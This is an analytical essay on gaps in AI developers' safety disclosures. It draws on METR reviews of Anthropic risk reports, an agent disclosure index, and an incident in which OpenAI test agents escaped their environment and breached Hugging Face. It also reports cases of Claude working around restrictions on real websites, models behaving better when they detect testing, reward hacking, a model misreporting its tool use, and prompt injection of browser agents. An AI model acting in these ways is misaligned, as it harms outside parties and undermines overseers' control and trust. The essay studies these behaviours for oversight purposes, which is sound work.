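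Simula's other main objection was that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software or on private evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets. The researchers found the same problem at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with saying more than either about how its models compared with competitors'. They also criticised a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. A user who got a poor answer because of this deliberate restriction might have blamed the model's ability.

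### When outsiders agree with a conclusion but not the evidence

METR's reviews test risk reports more directly, because its staff could see material that Anthropic kept from the public. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The argument relied heavily on a small survey of Anthropic staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

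METR found that the survey had too few respondents and that its answer options were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it replaced every researcher.

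METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The miscounted answer looks like carelessness, and the weak survey may have been the best Anthropic could produce quickly. Neither suggests that the company hid a result, but it did publish a firmer conclusion about a catastrophic hazard than its evidence could support.

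METR reached a similar verdict in a separate review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for the same model. It agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. In particular, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, and METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but a company does not have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

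By November the disagreement extended to whether Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an unusually thorough investigation in which a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying data about Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending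 on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

One of Anthropic's two tests for this danger is a doubling in the rate of progress. The estimate is almost exactly at that threshold, and its range extends well above and below it. Four days after METR published, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that it had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who accepted the company's decisions on biology and misalignment, strongly objected to this one. Both positions are compatible with METR's range, but an early warning threshold is meant to be triggered before anyone is certain, so a plausible crossing is harder to dismiss.

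Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the kinds of evidence that METR had to leave out. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. It was plainly selecting which evidence outsiders could see, though perhaps for a good reason, since such acceleration could be dangerous. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing its overall conclusions. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

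### Agents without a card of their own

Cards usually describe a model, but people increasingly use agents, products that combine a model with tools and let it act on their behalf. The AI Agent Index, led by researchers at the University of Cambridge, examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the main results:

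| Disclosure | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Data from third-party tests | 7 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 5 |

The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also build leading models. Many other developers rely on someone else's model and its documents. Leon Staufer, who led the update, said that they "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the model underneath. But an agent's planning, memory and tools create additional dangers. A model that may do little harm by giving a bad answer in a chat window could do a great deal with access to someone's email and credit card.

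Developers disclosed least about agents that operate a web browser. For these agents, 64 per cent of the safety information the researchers looked for was missing, compared with 43 per cent for chat agents, even though browser agents acted with more autonomy. Developers had documented weaknesses to prompt injection for only two of the 30 agents.

That omission does not fit the usual criticism that disclosures favour minor, controllable hazards. Prompt injection is measurable and largely controllable, and Anthropic and OpenAI report on it in detail. If developers in general favoured such hazards, many more of the 30 should have reported on it. A lack of test methods is also a poor explanation, because security researchers had already shown that a malicious web page could take over a browser agent. Some companies may have launched before they tested, while others may have tested and kept the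 results private. The index records only what developers disclosed, so it does not show which companies tested. Most of these companies publish hardly any safety evidence, which is a more basic problem than a preference for small hazards.

### How the Hugging Face incident became public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its data was affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that it was responsible and announced this a day later.

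OpenAI was therefore silent at first because it did not know what had happened, and it told the public quickly once it did. But it was partly responsible for not knowing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a security alert on 27 June, after which staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation. An internal team had seen related behaviour about a month earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

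The public learned the rest in stages. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, and OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis. By then the incident looked considerably larger. METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached systems belonging to at least two other outside parties, as well as some of its internal systems.

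METR and Redwood had access that outsiders rarely get, including about 1,300 agent transcripts and conversations with staff, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI had commissioned the work and asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, which fell after the missed warnings and before the discovery. Readers therefore had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how well it had supervised its tests. That account was fairly unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable but doesn't make it complete.

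OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents and did not respond when Forlini asked about this. The instructions could help outsiders judge how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the task. OpenAI also omitted examples of the agents' messages that its staff had already shown at the conference, so secrecy can hardly have been the reason. Its report was less technical than Hugging Face's, even though OpenAI ran the test and had far more of the evidence.

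The incident also exposed a limit of system cards. The agents ran on two models, and the one mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally. Such a prototype may never get a card, but it can still cause harm outside the company. Periodic risk reports are better suited to this problem, and Anthropic's August report discusses its coverage of unreleased models.

### Unflattering facts that Anthropic published

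After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Judging by the timing, they may have searched their records only after OpenAI's announcement, or they may have already known and waited. Anthropic's August Risk Report rated alignment risk higher because of such disclosures.

The same report revealed a failure that Anthropic had overlooked for much longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes an eleven-month gap in the coverage of the company's classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous exchanges. When Anthropic found the gap, it revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating was still no higher than "low". Its earlier assessments had relied on a safeguard that was weaker than the company believed. Devoting more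 space to biological weapons would not have corrected that mistake, because Anthropic did not know about the gap.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he at first doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. He added the condition that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Frank admissions make it more likely that a company is honest, but it could still admit to several embarrassing errors and hide a worse one.

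Anthropic disclosed more on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

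In one case in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. By the standards of a safety framework this was a very minor harm, and Anthropic could prevent a repetition by cutting off internet access. The company still published the incident, which matters mainly as a sign of a larger hazard, because a more capable model that ignores restrictions could do much worse. Fortune reported that the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

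## Hazards that can be measured get reported

A system card consists largely of test results, so a hazard that nobody can test for has no obvious place in it. In the contents list of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, both sections of the health chapter are about benchmarks. The alignment chapter has a section on how the model behaves when its search tool is broken and another on whether it falls for a trap in a hacking exercise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) states: "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it."

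If diffuse hazards are missing because they are hard to measure, developers may have left them out without hiding anything. Self-assessment would then be a poor explanation for the skew, because an honest outsider with the same tests would report much the same hazards.

### How rewards pull effort towards measurable work

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the standard account of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes argue that teachers will spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. This can happen even when teachers are hardworking and honest, because the school is paying them to raise test scores.

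The same reasoning can be applied to a safety team that divides its effort between two hazards. It puts effort t1 into a measurable hazard, such as prompt injection, and effort t2 into a diffuse one, such as emotional dependence. Each unit of effort brings the team a reward, a1 for the first hazard and a2 for the second. The reward might be a bonus, praise from management or a better table in the system card. Effort also has a cost:

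cost = (t1² + t2²)/2 + k·t1·t2

The number k measures how much the two kinds of work compete. If k is 0, work on one hazard does not affect how hard it is to work on the other. If k is between 0 and 1, the two compete for the same people and time, so each hour spent on prompt injection makes it harder to spend an hour on dependence.

The team adds effort on each hazard until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. The cost of one more unit of t1 is t1 + k·t2, and the cost of one more unit of t2 is t2 + k·t1. This gives two equations:

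a1 = t1 + k·t2

a2 = t2 + k·t1

The second equation can be rewritten as t2 = a2 − k·t1. Putting this into the first gives a1 = t1 + k·a2 − k²·t1, and therefore:

t1 = (a1 − k·a2)/(1 − k²)

t2 = (a2 − k·a1)/(1 − k²)

The table works through five cases.

| Case | k | a1 | a2 | Effort on the measurable hazard (t1) | Effort on the diffuse hazard (t2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
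| Higher reward for measurable work | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Equal rewards | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No competition between the two | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Work on one helps the other | −0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.47 |

At the starting point, work on the diffuse hazard earns 60 per cent of the reward for measurable work but gets only an eighth of the team's effort. When the reward for measurable work rises by a fifth, the team stops working on the diffuse hazard altogether, even though the reward for that work hasn't changed and nobody has decided that dependence matters less. A customer or regulator who asks for more thorough tests of prompt injection could unintentionally have this effect.

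Cutting a1 to 0.6 triples the effort on the diffuse hazard but lowers total effort from 1.07 to 0.80. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such a sacrifice can be worthwhile. In another of their examples, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time and work carefully, but can easily measure only punctuality. A bonus for finishing on time would draw the builder's attention away from careful work, so a fixed fee can be the better contract.

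In the original model, an employer cannot pay for what it cannot measure, so a2 would be zero, and so would effort on the diffuse hazard. Holmstrom and Milgrom avoid this result by assuming that people will do some work without extra pay because they enjoy it. The 0.6 in the example is best understood as representing this enjoyment, together with conscience and the respect of colleagues.

They also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easiest to measure and another does the rest. A developer that studies social effects in a separate team, as Google DeepMind plans to do in its new institute, roughly follows this advice. But that team may also publish its findings separately, which would leave the system card as lopsided as before, even if the company as a whole had become more balanced.

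### Where a safety team differs from the model

The most important difference is that the model treats what can be measured as fixed, while safety teams build new tests. A year of work on dependence might make it measurable. Holmstrom and Milgrom think their model best suits pay over a short period, such as a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. The model probably describes the weeks before a release better than it describes a long research programme.

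The model also assumes that the employer values both kinds of work. A school presumably wants curious pupils, but an AI company may not want good figures on how many jobs its products replace. If it doesn't, a low a2 reflects the company's preference rather than a problem of measurement. A company can also change k by hiring a second team, so that the two kinds of work no longer compete for the same people. The equations describe only how much effort goes into each hazard, so they cannot explain why a company would study a hazard and then leave the result out of its report.

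There is some evidence that measurement affects how ordinary firms organise work. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which use their own sales staff in some districts and independent agents in others. The best predictor of the choice was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. Measurement plausibly affects safety teams in a similar way, but this is an analogy from sales work.

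*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory with an AI system in place of the worker. Training rewards a model for doing well on what its developer evaluates, so the model may improve only there. This would distort a system card in a second way. The safety team concentrates on measurable hazards, and the model's scores may also make those hazards look better controlled than they are.

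### Why some hazards resist testing before release

Most pre-release tests examine what a model does in one conversation or task, so they can miss harms that arise only from many conversations combined. If a chatbot recommended the same bank to every customer, each answer might be sensible, but together they could badly damage competition.

Other harms appear too late for testing to catch. A developer may have a few weeks to test a model, while damage to users' own skills might take a year to show. Benchmarks can also miss harms that appear quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

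Some hazards, such as falling wages and certain technical failures, depend on what other companies do. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now support products in healthcare, finance and education, and that models developed separately may still share weaknesses. A developer that finds a flaw in its own model cannot easily find out how many hospitals rely on a competitor's model with the same flaw.

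Models can also recognise tests and change their behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

Catastrophic hazards can be just as hard to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control or take over. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra also thinks that nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster.

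Misaligned AI is hard to measure, yet it takes up a third of the hazard pages in Anthropic's September card. Developers must therefore be reporting hazards for which they can run some kind of test, whether or not the test measures the hazard well. A company can put a model through hundreds of simulated situations and publish what the model does, but it cannot run a similar test on the labour market.

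### How far measurement has improved

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a method that extends what testing can measure. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. Software then searches the new replies for bad behaviour. Because the conversations are real, the results show roughly how often a problem will occur in ordinary use, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts cannot do.

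OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. For one model, GPT-5.4, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release and checked them afterwards. Across all the models it studied, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 might have been forecast at 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The search also found a new fault that OpenAI says it would have caught before release, in which a model used its browser as a calculator while telling users that it was searching the web.

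The method seems to make tests harder for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and almost 100 per cent of some traditional tests.

By September the method had its own section in Astra's system card, where OpenAI used it to forecast misaligned behaviour among its internal coding agents. The new method had entered the company's disclosures within three months, as we would expect if a lack of tests had been keeping hazards out of them.

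However, the 20 behaviours were faults in the model's replies, such as lying about its tools or producing forbidden sexual content. OpenAI says the technique could in principle measure any property of a model in use. For example, the company could have counted how often the model encouraged a lonely user to keep talking instead of calling a friend. Such a count would not show whether people became lonelier, but it would provide some information. OpenAI's choice of behaviours therefore limited what it learned about diffuse harm, in addition to any limits of the method.

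OpenAI simulates one reply at a time, so it cannot see how a relationship with a chatbot develops over months. It also does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would happen about ten times a day on a service handling 100 million conversations daily, but it would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method is therefore poorly suited to both rare catastrophes and slow social harms, and OpenAI still uses targeted tests and red-teaming for rare dangers.

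Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. The estimates from public data are still accurate enough to be useful, especially for comparing models.

Economic effects are harder to study in this way because they occur outside the conversation. Since 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its Claude models by the work tasks involved. The index can show that accountants are using a model more, or that users are handing over whole tasks instead of asking for advice, but not whether an accounting firm has stopped hiring graduates. To find that out, someone would have to combine the developer's usage data with employment records and compare firms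 that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. Developers cannot do this with their own data alone, but they could make it much easier by sharing usage figures by occupation and region.

Measurement has advanced most for hazards that appear in a model's own behaviour. Developers hold data that could reveal early signs of some diffuse harms, but to measure the harms themselves, they would usually need evidence about people and firms that they cannot access.

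### Whether the missing test is an excuse

Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in reporting on privacy and data labellers' working conditions to real difficulty, because reliable methods are lacking. They attribute the gap on energy use to companies' priorities, because companies once reported it and then largely stopped.

Their own scores suggest that the first group is too generous to developers. On the scale from 0 to 3, Google's releases averaged 1.27 for privacy, OpenAI's 0.47 and Anthropic's 0.11. All three companies could have checked whether their models leaked personal data from training, so a lack of methods cannot fully explain the differences. Developers also don't need a benchmark to report how many people labelled their data, in which countries and for what pay. The workers' wellbeing is harder to assess, but the basic facts are in contracts and payrolls.

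When a company doesn't report a hazard, a lack of tests and a lack of motive are hard to tell apart as reasons, because both tend to affect the same hazards. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Those properties also make a hazard hard to test. Either reason could explain why a company doesn't mention inequality.

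The most informative cases are therefore those where the two explanations predict different things. Developers can measure energy use but gain little by publishing it, and they now report it less. They cannot reliably measure loss of control, but they have commercial reasons to prevent it, and they write about it at length. In both cases, the company's reasons for caring about a hazard predict what it reports better than the quality of the tests does.

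Developers can also improvise when they want evidence. Anthropic had no good test of how close its models were to automating research, so it surveyed its staff. METR found the survey weak, but Anthropic at least tried to measure the hazard. A company that took job losses equally seriously could survey its customers about hiring. The results would be rough and might over-represent customers who were happy with the product, but readers would have some evidence to examine.

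Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the lack of tests has an effect of its own. Reuel and colleagues found that sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most attention across developers' reports and outside evaluations. The outside evaluators were judging other people's models, so they presumably chose the subject partly because tests for it were available.

### If developers were entirely candid

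Universities give a rough idea of what would happen without the commercial pressure. Reports released with universities' models averaged 0.77 for detail, compared with 0.56 for companies' models. (The average for all developers is also 0.77, but it seems to include results published after release.) If companies matched the universities, they would close only about 9 per cent of the gap to the full score of 3. Non-profit groups also averaged 0.56.

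The comparison between universities and companies probably understates how much candour could improve risk reports. Universities have fewer staff and less money for tests than a leading AI company, and they too have reputations to protect. They also release different kinds of models. Still, the comparison suggests that removing the profit motive would not be enough to produce thorough reports.

The effect of candour would vary greatly by hazard. For energy use and labour conditions, developers could close most of the gap quickly, because they already have much of the information or can demand it from their suppliers. Meta's releases averaged 2.75 for environmental costs, so a nearly full account is possible. For emotional dependence, a candid developer could publish what its usage data show, but readers would still have to wait for long studies of users.

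The developer would have few results of its own to publish on job losses and the concentration of power. Acknowledging a risk requires no test, though, so it could still explain in a page or two why it was worried, what it knew about its customers and what evidence would change its mind. This would end companies' silence about these hazards, but most of the imbalance in pages would remain, because the same card might have 16 pages of results on weapons.

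## How people judge risks they think they control

A developer's staff could have good tests, hide nothing and still misjudge a model's dangers. People who can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off may feel safer than they are. Psychologists have studied this feeling for half a century, mostly in students and gamblers, and some of their best-known results are now in doubt.

If a sense of control makes people optimistic, developers should underestimate the hazards they can control, which is slightly different from what the critics describe. They might rate a risk "low" when the evidence supports only "moderate", but they wouldn't obviously write more pages about it, because people who think a danger is small have little reason to dwell on it. To explain the page counts, a critic has to add that people prefer to think about problems they can solve. That is plausible, but the classic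 experiments on control measured people's confidence in an outcome rather than what they chose to write about.

### Lottery tickets and the illusion of control

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of success higher than the real odds justify. She predicted that people would feel it even in games of pure chance if the game had features of a game of skill, such as competition or choice. In one study, participants cut cards against either a confident or a nervous opponent. In another, some people picked their own lottery ticket and others had no choice. Those who had picked were about twice as likely to refuse to sell their ticket, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

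*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes a later study in the series, which tested the effect of involvement. Some lottery ticket holders learned their three numbers over successive days, and others learned them all at once. On the day of the draw, both groups could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. In the first group 64 per cent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent in the second. A team that has spent months building a safeguard is far more involved than these ticket holders were, and might be just as slow to accept that another safeguard is better.

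Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) counted more than 5,000 citations of Langer's ticket study, but other researchers have had trouble replicating it. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate Langer's study and a related one in four experiments and failed in all four. *The deployment of personal luck* (2002), however, found that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win. Klusowski and colleagues later ran 17 experiments and found that choice rarely made people more confident unless it really improved their odds. People may also keep a ticket they chose without believing it is more likely to win, because they would hate to see it win for someone else.

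Choice alone is therefore a weak basis for explaining how AI companies judge risk. Unlike lottery players, developers also have some real control, since their filters do block dangerous requests. The error to look for is overestimating that partial control. Anthropic made such an error when it relied on classifiers with a gap in their coverage, although a pessimistic team might have missed the gap too.

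### Unrealistic optimism and the case against it

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. The more they believed that people could prevent a bad event by their own actions, the safer they felt from it.

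In *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002) combined 27 samples and confirmed that people who feel more control are more optimistic. The strength of the link varied with participants' nationality, student status and level of risk, and with how researchers measured optimism. *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* (Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, 2001) reports that an earlier version of the analysis, covering 21 studies, found a correlation of 0.49, which is large by the standards of psychology.

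The same review found much less evidence that people's optimism about a hazard depends on its severity. In seven of eight correlational studies, the severity of an event was unrelated to how optimistic people were about it. If these results apply to developers, a sense of control might distort their judgement of a hazard, but they would be no more complacent about severe hazards than about minor ones.

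Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, argue that much of the evidence for this optimism comes from the way researchers ask the question. Suppose that 6 per cent of people will get lung cancer and that everyone already knows their own future. They rate their chance against the average person's on a scale from −3 (much lower) to 3 (much higher). The unlucky 6 per cent answer 3, and the other 94 per cent cautiously answer −1. The average is

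0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

Everyone has answered correctly, but a researcher would normally read their answers as optimism. The scale stops at 3, so the ratings of the few people at high risk cannot balance those of the many at low risk. The same happens with any rare event, good or bad.

To separate this effect from wishful thinking, Harris and colleagues gave 102 students a list that included rare good events. The students thought they were less likely than average to marry a millionaire or to start work on more than £40,000, whereas wishful thinkers should have thought themselves more likely. An event's perceived frequency explained 58 per cent of the variation in the students' comparisons, and its perceived controllability explained another 6 per cent. Their desire for the event explained none of the variation on its own.

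Harris and colleagues also ran experiments with real money. In one, some participants received £5 but had to return it if they drew the one red counter from a bag of six at least once in four draws, replacing the counter after each draw. The chance of this happening is about 52 per cent. Participants estimated it at 46 per cent when someone stood to lose money and 37 per cent when nobody did. In an improved version, people thought they were more likely to lose their own £5 than another player was to lose theirs. An optimistic bias would have produced the opposite result in both experiments.

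This work explains the link between control and optimism without assuming bias, since people who can control a risk may actually reduce it. Non-smokers are right that their risk of lung cancer is below average. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards may likewise be right that its model is safer than a careless competitor's. Control and optimism would therefore be correlated even if everyone judged their own risk accurately.

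People can also show comparative optimism while overestimating their own risk. *Overview of Moderators*, a summary of Marie Helweg-Larsen's research, describes a survey of 813 people with poorly controlled high blood pressure. They rated their risk of a heart attack as lower than that of similar people, but higher than the figure calculated for them. Similarly, a safety team could be too confident that its model is safer than a rival's while overestimating the danger from both.

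The people in these studies were all judging harm to themselves. Someone who writes a system card is mostly judging harm that a product might do to strangers, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to system cards.

One experiment in Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's review may better explain why diffuse hazards get so little attention. Researchers told students that they would be tested for a medical condition with severe consequences. While the students expected to wait three or four weeks for the results, most thought they were safer than the average student. They stopped thinking so when they learned that the results would arrive within moments. Developers get quick feedback on offensive answers, which can spread online within hours of a release, but they may wait years to learn how a model affected wages or users' skills. If the students' reaction is typical, optimism should last longest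 for slow harms, whether or not anyone feels in control of them.

A good record can have a similar effect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that bad drivers who speed and tailgate on trip after trip without an accident conclude that they are skilful. A developer that has released 20 models without a disaster has some evidence of safety, but not much. If each release had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there would still be an 82 per cent chance of 20 releases without one.

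### Dread and the things people fail to notice

People fear hazards more when they feel unable to control them, which counts somewhat against critics who say AI developers' disclosures favour minor, controllable hazards. Paul Slovic's influential 1987 account of risk perception identified two main factors: dread, which is strongest for dangers that seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and unfamiliarity, which is strongest for dangers that are new or hard to observe. An AI system that escapes human control would rank high on both, while a rude chatbot would rank low.

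Nuclear power was the classic case. Slovic and colleagues reported that it aroused more dread than almost any other technology, while people often underestimated the risks of diagnostic X-rays, which also use radiation. Opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes and thought it might kill hundreds of thousands of people or more. The industry considered such an accident extremely unlikely and expected its layers of safety systems to limit the damage if one happened.

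Slovic and colleagues allowed that experts, as well as the public, could misjudge risks. A disaster that is easy to imagine seems more likely than it is, which can exaggerate public fear. But experts also rely on what they can imagine, so the people running a plant can overlook ways for it to fail and underestimate the risk.

Opinion about AI has not divided in quite this way. In the survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, the public worried much more about the immediate harms of AI than about catastrophe, which is not what we would expect if dread drove their judgments. Among AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Several heads of leading AI companies have spent 2026 warning of disaster, which few heads of nuclear power companies ever did. It is hard to say how far apart the groups are, because they were asked different questions in the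 surveys. The Delphi panel included too few people from frontier AI companies to compare them with everyone else.

Developers' documents suggest that their staff feel dread too. People who felt comfortably in charge of their models would probably not give misaligned AI as much space as Anthropic did in its September card. Safety teams may attract people who already worry about catastrophe and would develop any sense of control only after taking the job.

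A mental shortcut that psychologists call availability better explains the neglect of diffuse hazards. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can remember or imagine examples. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, relative to undramatic ones that kill one person at a time, such as diabetes and asthma. One set of estimates had homicide killing almost four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes actually killed twice as many as homicide.

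Newspapers had a similar bias. Two American papers on opposite coasts printed about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The papers may have misled their readers or printed what readers already cared about.

The estimates also varied much less than the actual numbers of deaths. Heart disease killed about 369,000 times as many Americans as botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, but people's average estimates for the two differed by a factor of only about 130. Someone who underestimates differences in scale this much when thinking about AI could treat a disaster with a million deaths as only somewhat worse than one with a thousand. They could also overlook a small harm to each of a hundred million users, because no single case is memorable.

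If dread and availability together shape what developers disclose, their documents should give a lot of space to vivid catastrophes and little to gradual social harm. The frontier safety frameworks largely fit this pattern, which the illusion of control predicts less well.

### What readers miss when a list is incomplete

People may also fail to notice that a hazard is missing. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail. Theirs listed reasons a car might not start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

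Other students saw a version with three of the six main branches removed. Most of them did not move all the missing causes into "all other problems", as they would have if they had kept those causes in mind. The experimenters later repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average.

| Who saw the shortened tree | "All other problems" in the full tree | Correct share in the shortened tree | Share that people gave |
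|---|---|---|---|
| Students (starting system, ignition and mischief removed) | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students (battery, fuel and engine removed) | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics (starting system, ignition and mischief removed) | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made 41 per cent of the necessary adjustment when shown the same shortened tree, compared with 16 per cent for the students. The difference could be partly luck, since there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people with more knowledge of a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

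If readers treat the contents list of a system card in the same way, they will assume that the hazards in it account for nearly all the danger. A card with no heading for concentration of power would then make weapons and cyberattacks look like a larger share of the danger than they are. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start, so an incomplete card might make a model seem safer overall.

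A general warning that a list is incomplete may not stop readers from overlooking what it omits. Participants overlooked the gaps even though their instructions said that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Anthropic states in its risk reports that it covers only a few catastrophic risks. That is honest, but readers may need the names of the hazards it left out.

The number of pages a developer gives to each hazard might matter less than critics suppose. When Fischhoff and colleagues varied the amount of detail under each branch of a fault tree, people's estimates hardly changed, and a bare mention was enough for them to judge how much trouble a branch would cause. Splitting a branch in two had a bigger effect, because people then attributed about 30 per cent more failures to the same problems. This evidence suggests that a single page headed "concentration of power"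 could correct much of a reader's impression, even next to 16 pages on weapons. It also suggests that fraud, propaganda and child safety would seem a larger share of the risk under three headings than under one.

Readers of a system card have a harder task than the students did. Most people have some idea why cars don't start, and could have thought of the ignition if they had tried, but few could list the ways AI might damage a labour market. A professional who reads many cards, however, would probably learn what they usually omit.

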